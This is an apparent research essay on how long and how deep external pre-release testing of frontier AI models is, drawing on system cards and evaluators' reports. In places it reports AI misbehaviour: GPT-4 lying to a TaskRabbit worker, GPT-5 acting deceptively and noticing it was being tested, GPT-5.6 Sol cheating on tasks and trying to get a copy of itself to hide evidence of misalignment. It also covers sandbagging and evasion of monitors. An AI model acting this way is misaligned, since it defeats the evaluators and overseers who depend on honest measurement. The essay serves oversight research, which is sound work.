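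AISI previously had much deeper access. A year earlier, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, in configurations that the public never saw. AISI had also tested the predecessor, Mythos 5. In that round of cyber tests, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. The pause may explain the decision about Mythos 5.1, but Ticong does not specify the reason. AISI could still test the model later, but any warning would then come after the launch.

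The table below lists the testing windows with reported lengths or dates. The GPT-4 row relies on the Financial Times's sources. The next four rows come from OpenAI's system cards, the two on Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's, and the last from Ticong.

| Model and date of release or system card | Tester | Window | Version tested | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Up to six months | Not specified | Some dangerous capabilities found only after two months |
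| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | External red teamers | About six weeks | Various snapshots | None given for the length |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 14 days (early version), 6 days (later version) | Both | Could not confidently put an upper bound on capabilities |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Quick experiments; limited assurances only |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Sandbagging might not show in outputs; limited assurances only |
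| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot | Few scenarios; could miss rare sabotage |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Apollo Research | Access from 24 January | Two checkpoints, at least one early | Declined to give a formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | None | No pre-release test |

### Whether windows have become shorter

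The downward trend in calendar days depends heavily on GPT-4. If the Financial Times's sources are right, windows at OpenAI fell from months to days or weeks within two years, but only GPT-4 had a six-month window. Since September 2024 there has been no steady decline. METR's windows at OpenAI went from two weeks to one, back to two, and then to four for GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, the only one of these to meet the European Union's 20-day standard. AISI's windows for Anthropic's models got shorter, but a three-day test for sabotage and a full capability evaluation are too different to compare directly. The accounts from July 2026 suggest a recent fall, at least for some testers.

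Testing effort has more clearly fallen relative to what the models require. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. It was about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, 1.5 hours for o3, and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure robust. METR changed its task set over this period, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the increase is too large for that change to explain.

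Longer tasks use up a testing window quickly. An 11-hour task needs around 300 times as many tokens as a 30-minute one, based on interpolation between AISI's token estimates for hour-long and week-long tasks, with a week taken as 40 hours. At the same token rate, a tester would need almost six years to make as many attempts at 11-hour tasks, which are near GPT-5.6 Sol's limit, as 7 days allowed at 30-minute tasks, which are near GPT-4.5's. This estimate is crude, and developers can raise rate limits. But even a fourfold increase in days, such as METR got between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, makes up for very little of the difference.

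A faster connection also wouldn't shorten some tests. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, an agent has 24 hours to work on a machine-learning competition, and OpenAI allowed up to 100 hours in some experiments. A tester can run many attempts in parallel, but a week has only 168 hours. If a 100-hour run reveals a fault in the scaffold, the tester can't fix it and complete another 100-hour run within the week.

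The tests also have to become harder. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online essay, argues that METR needs tasks of 16 hours to 5 days, because a 98% success rate on its 82 shortest tasks provides almost no information. The essay calls this easy to fix because METR has the money. That may be right for software tasks, which METR can build before a window opens. Cybersecurity tests are harder to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished flaws in real software. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

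However, testers have become more efficient. They can reuse tasks and scaffolds, have models read the transcripts, and check a developer's results instead of producing all of their own. They can therefore do more work in a week in 2026 than they could in 2023. It is doubtful that they can do 300 times more, so the margin of external tests has probably shrunk even where testers get more days.

### What testers can and cannot report

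A tester's account is good evidence of what the tester did not manage to do. When METR wrote that it could not put an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities, it knew which failures it had left unfixed but not how much better the model would have done without them. The early gains from scaffolding suggested that more would follow, but there were too few results to show where performance would level off. Measuring what a short test missed requires testing the same model again with more effort.

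The available accounts are also a selective sample. At least five outside organisations tested o3 before its release (METR, Apollo, the cybersecurity company Pattern Labs and the two government institutes), but OpenAI gave the length of the work only for METR. METR's published list of evaluation reports has 15 entries, 12 of them on work in partnership with a developer. Of those 12, nine cover an OpenAI model and five an Anthropic model (two cover both). None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has given METR access and tokens. A table of known windows therefore mostly describes two companies that allow outsiders to publish something. Other companies' windows could be longer, but a company that gave testers generous access would have good reason to advertise it.

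Inconclusive tests are especially likely to go unreported. Apollo tried to assess Opus 4.6 but reached no conclusion, and readers know this only because Anthropic included it in the system card.

Developers can also influence the wording of reports. For both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR wrote in the GPT-5.6 Sol report that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and that it did not change any of its conclusions or their tone as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

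Companies give access voluntarily, which puts a subtler pressure on testers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on the companies and "have to stay on their good side", and that this leads to short windows and limited access. A tester who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to understate how bad a testing window was. The Financial Times's unnamed sources could complain more freely, but people with grievances are also more likely to talk to journalists. The dates in system cards are less prone to either bias. Developers can easily publish these dates, and could add each tester's rate limit and number of attempts without revealing anything about how their models work.

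## The model access that external testers have received

The version of the model testers have and what the developer lets them do with it also affect how much they can learn in a week. Access was already a problem in early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. These tests are the oldest evaluations listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

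ARC tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to new servers without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and running a phishing attack on a particular person. In another task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

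ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune them, and it never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote in the document that accompanied the launch that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge such risks. By OpenAI's own account, then, nobody had reliably judged them when the public got GPT-4. The tests of Claude also lacked fine-tuning.

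### Fine-tuning

The lack of fine-tuning mattered a great deal in 2023, because developers had not yet trained their models much to work as agents. GPT-4 might have failed ARC's tasks because it could not do the individual steps, or because it had rarely seen a long task completed. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples of successful runs could have shown which explanation was right. OpenAI conceded that training for the task could change the results, and later experiments have measured how large such gains can be.

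Since then, published accounts have described external testers receiving many other kinds of access, but seldom fine-tuning access. In its 2025 statement on external testing, OpenAI listed early checkpoints, selected results of its own evaluations, models with fewer safeguards and reasoning traces. The statement mentions fine-tuning only for gpt-oss, where OpenAI did the training itself. Outside assessors reviewed that work over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final training process as a result. The assessors could improve the experiment this way, but could not run a different one if they doubted its design.

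After testing GPT-5 in 2025, METR wrote that more capable models would need more rigorous testing methods, perhaps including fine-tuning to better elicit their capabilities. METR's June 2026 list of what OpenAI had provided for testing GPT-5.6 Sol did not include fine-tuning.

This evidence does not rule out that an external tester has fine-tuned a closed frontier model since 2023. The contracts are confidential, and government testers in particular may have had access that nobody has described publicly. But if such fine-tuning were common, developers would probably report it in their system cards, since they have every reason to publicize it.

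Paying customers have sometimes had more access than external testers. After GPT-4o's release, a tester could have bought fine-tuning like any customer, but that is a poor substitute for access before release. Charnock and colleagues also specify that testers need "unfiltered" fine-tuning, and a commercial service that screens out harmful training data would reject the examples that matter when testing for dangerous capabilities.

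### Refusals and helpful-only models

A model scores zero on a task whether it refuses or is unable to do it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compares answers from an early version and the launch version. When asked how to avoid detection while laundering money, the early version answered, but the launch version refused. Someone who saw only the launch version's answer would not have learned how much the model knew about money laundering.

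Suppose a model refuses a share r of the tasks in a test, and would succeed at a share s if it tried them all. If it refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, its score is:

measured score = (1 − r) × s

If refusals count as failures, a score of 20% could come from a model that attempts every task and succeeds at 20% of them, or from one that refuses 75% of the tasks and succeeds at 80% of the rest. Testers can count the open refusals and correct for them, but the model probably refuses the most dangerous tasks most often, so its success rate on the tasks it attempts may not apply to the ones it refuses. A model that refuses every task scores zero regardless of what it can do.

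Refusals hid both strong and weak results when SecureBio tested the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model with its safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tests and long written tasks, and so scored zero. SecureBio also had a helpful-only version, which scored 0.975 out of 1 on a task called Fragment Design, 0.825 on designing plasmids (small rings of DNA), and 0.15 on automating a laboratory procedure, where the human score was 0.22.

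SecureBio could at least see that the model was refusing. Newer safety training makes withheld information harder to detect. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which answer a risky question in general terms and leave out the usable detail. Experts who tested GPT-4 on weapons questions found many answers too vague to use and counted this as a weakness of the model. With GPT-5, a vague answer could equally result from successful safety training. A tester with only the public version would have to guess the cause, and a grading program that looks for correct details would mark the answer wrong in either case.

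The developer may also run separate filters around the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a fast classifier to detect biology content and a second model to decide whether users could see the answer. A tester therefore also needs these filters switched off. Brundage and colleagues call the general problem "refusal contamination" and say that auditors may need access to versions with minimal safeguards.

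Helpful-only versions sometimes score lower than ordinary ones. On SecureBio's short-answer and multiple-choice benchmarks, where refusals were rare, the ordinary GPT-5 scored 53.7% on questions about human pathogens and the helpful-only version scored 42.9%. OpenAI's earlier model o3 showed a similar gap, with 58.3% for the ordinary version and 46.0% for the helpful-only one. The extra training that removes refusals may have damaged some knowledge, or the versions may have differed in other ways (the two GPT-5 versions carry dates 13 days apart). A tester who had only the helpful-only version would have underestimated GPT-5 on these questions. The safest course is to test both versions and take the higher score on each task.

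Testers also cannot rely on a helpful-only version to learn how the public model will behave with users. Apollo Research found that the ordinary GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs designed to tempt it, while the helpful-only version did so in 28%.

OpenAI's statement suggests that it has offered such versions fairly widely, at least where it saw a need. Testers in cybersecurity and biology tested models with and without safeguards. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer, OpenAI also gave a helpful-only model to a panel of biologists and other specialists. They tried their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. By default, though, testers get the version meant for the public, and OpenAI decides when an evaluation needs more than that.

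Timing can reduce the value of this access. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5 labelled 26 July, and OpenAI published the system card on 7 August. If the label is the version's date, SecureBio had at most 12 days with it before release.

Contracts can also limit external tests. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat outputs from any model version not yet released to the public as OpenAI's confidential information. Outputs from an ordinary checkpoint stop being confidential once OpenAI releases that checkpoint. Helpful-only versions are not normally released, so on a plain reading, the results from them, which are the most informative, stay under OpenAI's control the longest.

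### Rate limits

OpenAI's account of what it offers testers and the complaints about shared, rate-limited connections that Axios collected in July 2026 can both be true. OpenAI described which versions testers receive, not how many requests they can send, and the testers were complaining about volume. Axios also did not name the developers responsible. OpenAI gives some testers credits towards the cost of using its models, but these do not raise the number of tokens a tester may use per minute.

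Deeper access makes the shortage worse, because every additional version needs its own runs. SecureBio ran each of its evaluations ten times per version. In the earlier example of a shared connection, a tester with 90 attempts would have only 45 each for the ordinary model and the helpful-only one.

OpenAI's own tests show how a low cap on attempts can hide a capability. In one simulated attack, a model has to gain higher privileges on a small network. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts when OpenAI first tested it, but succeeded once when OpenAI later made 30 attempts. If its true success rate was one in 30, a tester limited to 16 attempts would see only failures 58% of the time.

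A cap need not severely limit testing, however. Apollo had only rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning and still collected more than 4,600 samples in over 180 test environments. That is plenty for estimating an overall rate of deception, but an even spread would give only about 25 samples per environment. Even if none of the 25 samples from an environment contained deception, the true rate there could still be as high as 11%.

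### Reasoning traces

Ordinary users of OpenAI's reasoning models see at most a summary of the reasoning. Testers with the raw traces can find out why a run failed. A model that works out the right answer and withholds it could produce the same final output as one that misunderstands the task. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend the traces to distinguish refusals and other apparent underperformance from real limits in capability. Traces can partly replace a helpful-only model for this purpose, but they can't show how well a model that held something back would have performed.

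Reasoning traces also help testers detect sandbagging and cheating. METR had warned that sandbagging by o3 might not show in its outputs, but for GPT-5 it could also check the traces. It ran an automated monitor, based on the smaller model o4-mini, over the traces of 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Staff who read traces themselves noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly, which the monitor's verdict did not cover. GPT-5 correctly recognised a task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge in one run, but guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation in others.

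Apollo, too, found GPT-5 reasoning about what a grader would want. The model showed awareness of being tested less often in runs where it acted deceptively, which suggests that it behaved better partly because of that awareness. Without the reasoning traces, Apollo would have had the 4% deception rate but no sign that the rate might be higher when the model is unaware of being tested.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. This gives testers some reason to trust reasoning traces for catching complicated schemes, which a model can hardly carry out without writing something down. The result is less reassuring for simple schemes, because a model may not need to reason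 at all to give a deliberately wrong answer to an easy question.

The absence of suspicious reasoning is also ambiguous. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The model may have been worse at recognising tests. It may also have recognised them without saying so, a possibility OpenAI raised in its system card. A lack of such reasoning is even weaker evidence if a developer has penalised a model for what it writes there, and only the developer knows whether that happened.

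### Information from the developer

METR used both reasoning traces and answers to questions of this kind to evaluate GPT-5 in August 2025. METR had the model for about four weeks, and OpenAI said the work took three. Whether the test met the European Union's 20-day standard depends on which figure one uses, because three weeks contain only 15 working days. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours.

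On this basis, it tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, strategically mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or survive and replicate outside human control. It added that these conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

A year earlier METR had declined to put any upper bound on the abilities of o1-preview. A time horizon alone would not have justified the change, because a low score always has several possible explanations. The model might be hiding its abilities, METR's scaffold might be poor, or OpenAI's staff might know a technique that METR had never heard of. METR therefore drew up a checklist of the assumptions behind its conclusions and asked OpenAI to confirm them. OpenAI stated, among other things, that:

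- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the abilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute;
- it had no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance.

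The last of these directly addresses under-elicitation. METR could not match OpenAI's elicitation effort, but it could ask whether OpenAI had found anything that METR had missed. If OpenAI answered truthfully, METR got much of the benefit of that work without having to repeat it. The statement about training also made the traces more trustworthy. METR wrote that the background information gave it much higher confidence than in its earlier pre-release tests.

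Part of that confidence came from the model itself rather than from METR's access to it. GPT-5's abilities seemed so far from what the dangerous scenarios would require that even a considerable underestimate would not have changed the conclusions. METR had also found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that those failures were real. With o1-preview, METR had thought that most of the remaining failures were fixable.

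The assurances also come from the company whose model is under test, which weakens them. When METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, it said that it had not verified OpenAI's answers and was assuming they were true. The checklist still has some value, since a company can more easily leave an awkward fact out of a system card than give a false answer to a direct question.

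A truthful answer can also mislead, because OpenAI can only report the techniques it knows. A developer that had hardly looked for better ones could honestly say it knew of none. In the same system card, OpenAI warned that its own scores on hacking challenges were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. That is compatible with what it told METR, but it means the assurance reflects only OpenAI's past effort and doesn't rule out later users finding better techniques.

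For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI changed this assurance to say that it had shared with METR any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically. This is more useful if such techniques exist, because the tester can try them. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and the estimated time horizon was less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for different kinds of work. Access to a developer's tools evidently does not guarantee better elicitation, although the two sets of tasks were not quite the same.

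Other information would help testers choose what to test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose, for instance, how much of the training data could have both peaceful and harmful uses, which would indicate what the model may have learned. A tester who can see the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can check whether a failure comes from an instruction rather than a lack of ability.

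Even full answers would have come late for some risks. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous in any of these respects, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can do damage inside the company, or after being stolen, long before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, has made a similar argument for external tests during training.

### Deeper access without a usable bound

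In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR more access for testing GPT-5.6 Sol than it had for GPT-5. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. The table compares this access with what testers received in the earlier tests. "Not reported" means only that the published accounts do not mention such access.

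| Test | Version without safeguards | Fine-tuning | Reasoning traces | Information from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, GPT-4, 2023 | Several early versions, safeguards not specified | No | Model reasoned in its ordinary output | Not reported |
| SecureBio, GPT-5, 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Apollo, GPT-5, 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Yes, rate-limited | Not reported |
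| METR, GPT-5, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, in some assessments | Answers to a checklist |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Answers to a longer checklist |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Yes ("railfree") | Not reported | Yes, raw | Questionnaire answers, scaffold guide, internal incidents, benchmark scores |

Despite all this, METR could not say how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the final tests would check. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

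| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these rules is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the estimate too low, and counting it as a success can make it too high. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

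METR's access addressed other problems. A version without guardrails reduces refusals, the traces make it easier to see what the model is doing, and the guide lowers the risk of a badly configured scaffold. But METR lacked a set of long tasks that the model could pass only by doing the work. To create such a set, it would have had to close the loopholes, reword the instructions (which, it noted, can affect how often a model cheats) and run the tasks again. That takes time and tokens more than deeper access. Fine-tuning might have helped, since METR could have trained the model not to cheat, but this might also have taught the model to cheat less visibly.

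The access was still useful because it let METR recognize that its measurement had failed. A tester who missed the cheating would have reported a time horizon of over 270 hours, and one who noticed only half of it would have reported a lower figure, with no sign in either case that anything was wrong.

METR nevertheless reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well be right, but because METR's own measurement was unusable, it had to rely on the developer's results, which an external test is supposed to check.

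OpenAI had also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse behaviour too. METR would worry more if a future model seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid the monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an embedded evaluator might have.

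## Experiments on what more elicitation effort reveals

Even with deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not tell how much capability its test had missed. One way to find out is to keep the model fixed and vary only the elicitation effort. Researchers have done this with fine-tuning, token budgets and scaffolds, and the results allow rough estimates of how much a tester misses with one week and black-box access.

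### Fine-tuning models that hide an ability

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 50%, testers still don't know whether its real limit is 50% or 90%. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by training a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password gave them the true limit, which they then tried to reach without the password.

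The experiments used open models with about 7 billion weights, which was small even in 2024. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the models' hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. In code and maths, the models scored nearly as well after this training as they did with the password. They stayed well below that level when explaining errors in code, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations well.

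The training also carried over between topics. Examples from one group of maths problems unlocked the others, often even when each group had its own password. But examples from a field in which the model had never learned to hold back were not very effective. This limits testers who can only use a commercial fine-tuning service that rejects dangerous examples. Training on harmless examples instead would probably help only if the model was holding back on those too.

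The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as examples, the scores rose above Llama's own but often stayed far below the true limit, however many examples they used. They point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. External testers would therefore need experts to write good examples of dangerous work, though the experts could do this before the testing window opens.

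Testers who can recognise a correct answer but have no examples to train on can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the locked model's hidden ability to write code and explain errors, as long as the weak model it imitated was good enough. Reinforcement learning worked less well in maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

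Reinforcement learning also needs far more computation. In one version, the researchers generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If each answer is a short program of 1,000 tokens, the total is 32 million tokens, which a tester could easily generate in a week. If each is an attempt at a long hacking task that uses 10 million tokens, the total is 320 billion, more than 350 times what the five-day tester in the earlier example could use.

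A black-box tester who asked these locked models ordinary questions would have measured only the weak model's performance and missed everything above it. That is the most such a tester could have missed, since a clever prompt might have got past the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to block such prompts and consider their models a poor fit for judging prompting methods. With fine-tuning access, the same tester might have needed only a handful of examples to recover the hidden performance.

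These numbers probably don't carry over to current models. The lock was a simple rule, which the researchers mostly added at the end of training. When they trained tiny models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Naturally hidden abilities may also depend on context in more complicated ways. The known examples are few and fairly mild, such as models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The general result, that good examples overcome deliberate underperformance more reliably than further questions do, seems more likely to hold.

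### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 experiment with gpt-oss used a much larger model and tested abilities that nobody had planted. Anyone can download and fine-tune gpt-oss, so testers who didn't fine-tune it would have had no advantage over its users in drawing out its abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. The researchers trained one version not to refuse requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

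Biology scores rose substantially. The public version scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat an approximate expert score of 20%. The trained version remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests.

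In hacking, training improved the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount within the margin of error. None of the versions could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The team also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions, and using a scaffold that generated several next steps and had the model choose the best. Neither added more than four percentage points.

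Wallace and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the biology gains came mostly from the model no longer refusing and from its use of a web browser. On the hacking tasks, the original model never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on that kind of work, so a little more training did not change much.

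An external tester with a helpful-only version and a scaffold that includes a browser could have obtained most of the biology gains without fine-tuning access. In hacking, a black-box tester would have lost a few points at most. But a tester with only the public version would have lost nearly everything on the questions that version refused. On this evidence, access to a helpful-only version is more useful than permission to fine-tune, at least for a model that isn't deliberately underperforming.

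OpenAI may not have found the model's real limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, and that their scaffolds were simpler than some that other researchers had found to work better. They add that restoring the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might produce further gains. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, so it had less reason to keep looking once the results were reassuring. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the trained model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

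It is unclear whether the small hacking gain would hold for a current closed model. Developers now train their models more heavily to work as agents, which should leave less for a tester's fine-tuning to add. However, if poor time management and clumsy tool use no longer hold a model back, its main limit may be a lack of specialist knowledge, which fine-tuning could help with. A stronger model may also learn more from the same training data. The result on refusals is more likely to carry over, since the GPT-5 tests described above showed the same pattern in a closed model.

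Wallace and colleagues also extended a curve fitted to their results to estimate that, through repetition alone, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. The effort that testers should expect from users therefore depends on the type of attack as well as the attacker's resources.

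### Token budgets

Computation is the easiest kind of effort to vary, and the strongest evidence that it matters comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. These are 80% time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is a stricter measure than METR's usual 50% horizon.

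Using 20 times as many tokens therefore made the horizon about seven times as long. If a power law connects those two points, the horizon grows roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.65, and using a tenth as many tokens divides the horizon by about 4.5.

This allows an estimate for the testers in the earlier example. The estimate assumes that they make five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag challenges that AISI used, and use the full allowance on every attempt. The first and last horizons below are approximately AISI's measurements, and the two in between are interpolated.

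| Testing window | Total tokens | Tokens per attempt | Estimated 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days, connection shared by four testers | 0.9 billion | 2.5 million | 2 hours |
| 5 days, sole use | 3.6 billion | 10 million | 5 hours |
| 28 days, shared | 5 billion | 14 million | 6 hours |
| 28 days, sole use | 20 billion | 57 million | 14 hours |

The tester with one week on a shared connection would report a horizon about a seventh as long as the tester with four weeks and sole use of the connection. Both reports would be correct for the budgets used, but a reader who saw only the first could conclude that the model can't complete hacking tasks that take an afternoon, when it can complete some that take more than a day. In practice the gap may be smaller, because many attempts succeed or stop before they reach the token limit, and the tester can use the spare tokens on harder tasks.

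Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, found much the same with its own tasks and a limit of 1,000 turns (steps in which the model acts and reads the result), which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of AISI's tasks explains the gains. AISI warned that it could not say exactly how much of the gains came from the models and how much from the scaffold, and that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two longer attacks, one of 32 steps on a company network and one of 7 steps on an industrial control system. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, and AISI saw no plateau.

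Outside cybersecurity, the results are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gains. On the first two benchmarks, gains varied considerably between models.

| Benchmark | Usual upper limit per attempt | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
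| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |

Evaluators already allow many tokens on the software benchmarks in the last two rows, so McFadyen and colleagues measured only the last part of the curve, where gains are small. Tokens still matter for software, since according to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A limit of 10 million tokens per attempt would therefore lower a tester's SWE-Bench Pro score only slightly, but a limit of 1 million would lower it a lot. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it rests on only 12 problems.

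### When METR thought 2 million tokens were enough

METR originally capped each attempt at 2 million tokens. It chose a limit that would not hold agents back, since agents at the time stopped improving well before reaching it. When METR tested o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it apparently raised the cap to 16 million but left Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2 million. Its staff mostly did not expect a larger budget to make a meaningful difference, though they conceded that the old limit might be out of date.

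They may well have been right about the older models. Until late 2025, according to AISI, many models reached a plateau quickly because they lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. Giving them more tokens mostly led to more of the same failures. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that the continued gains in hacking may not extend to all software tasks.

The budget at which one model stops improving is a poor guide to where the next will. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. A tester who bases the budget on where the previous model stopped improving will tend to underestimate the new one. This mistake is easy to make in a short testing window, which leaves no time to find the new plateau.

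The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the time horizon in cybersecurity had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and acknowledged that the limit understates what frontier models can do. For models released in the year before its July 2026 report, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. Testers who use past trends to correct for a short test may therefore correct too little, because trends measured with small budgets are too shallow.

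On four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed in this way, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. An old token budget may therefore be more than enough for old tasks but too small for the hardest new ones, so testers who are short of tokens should save most of them for the hard tasks.

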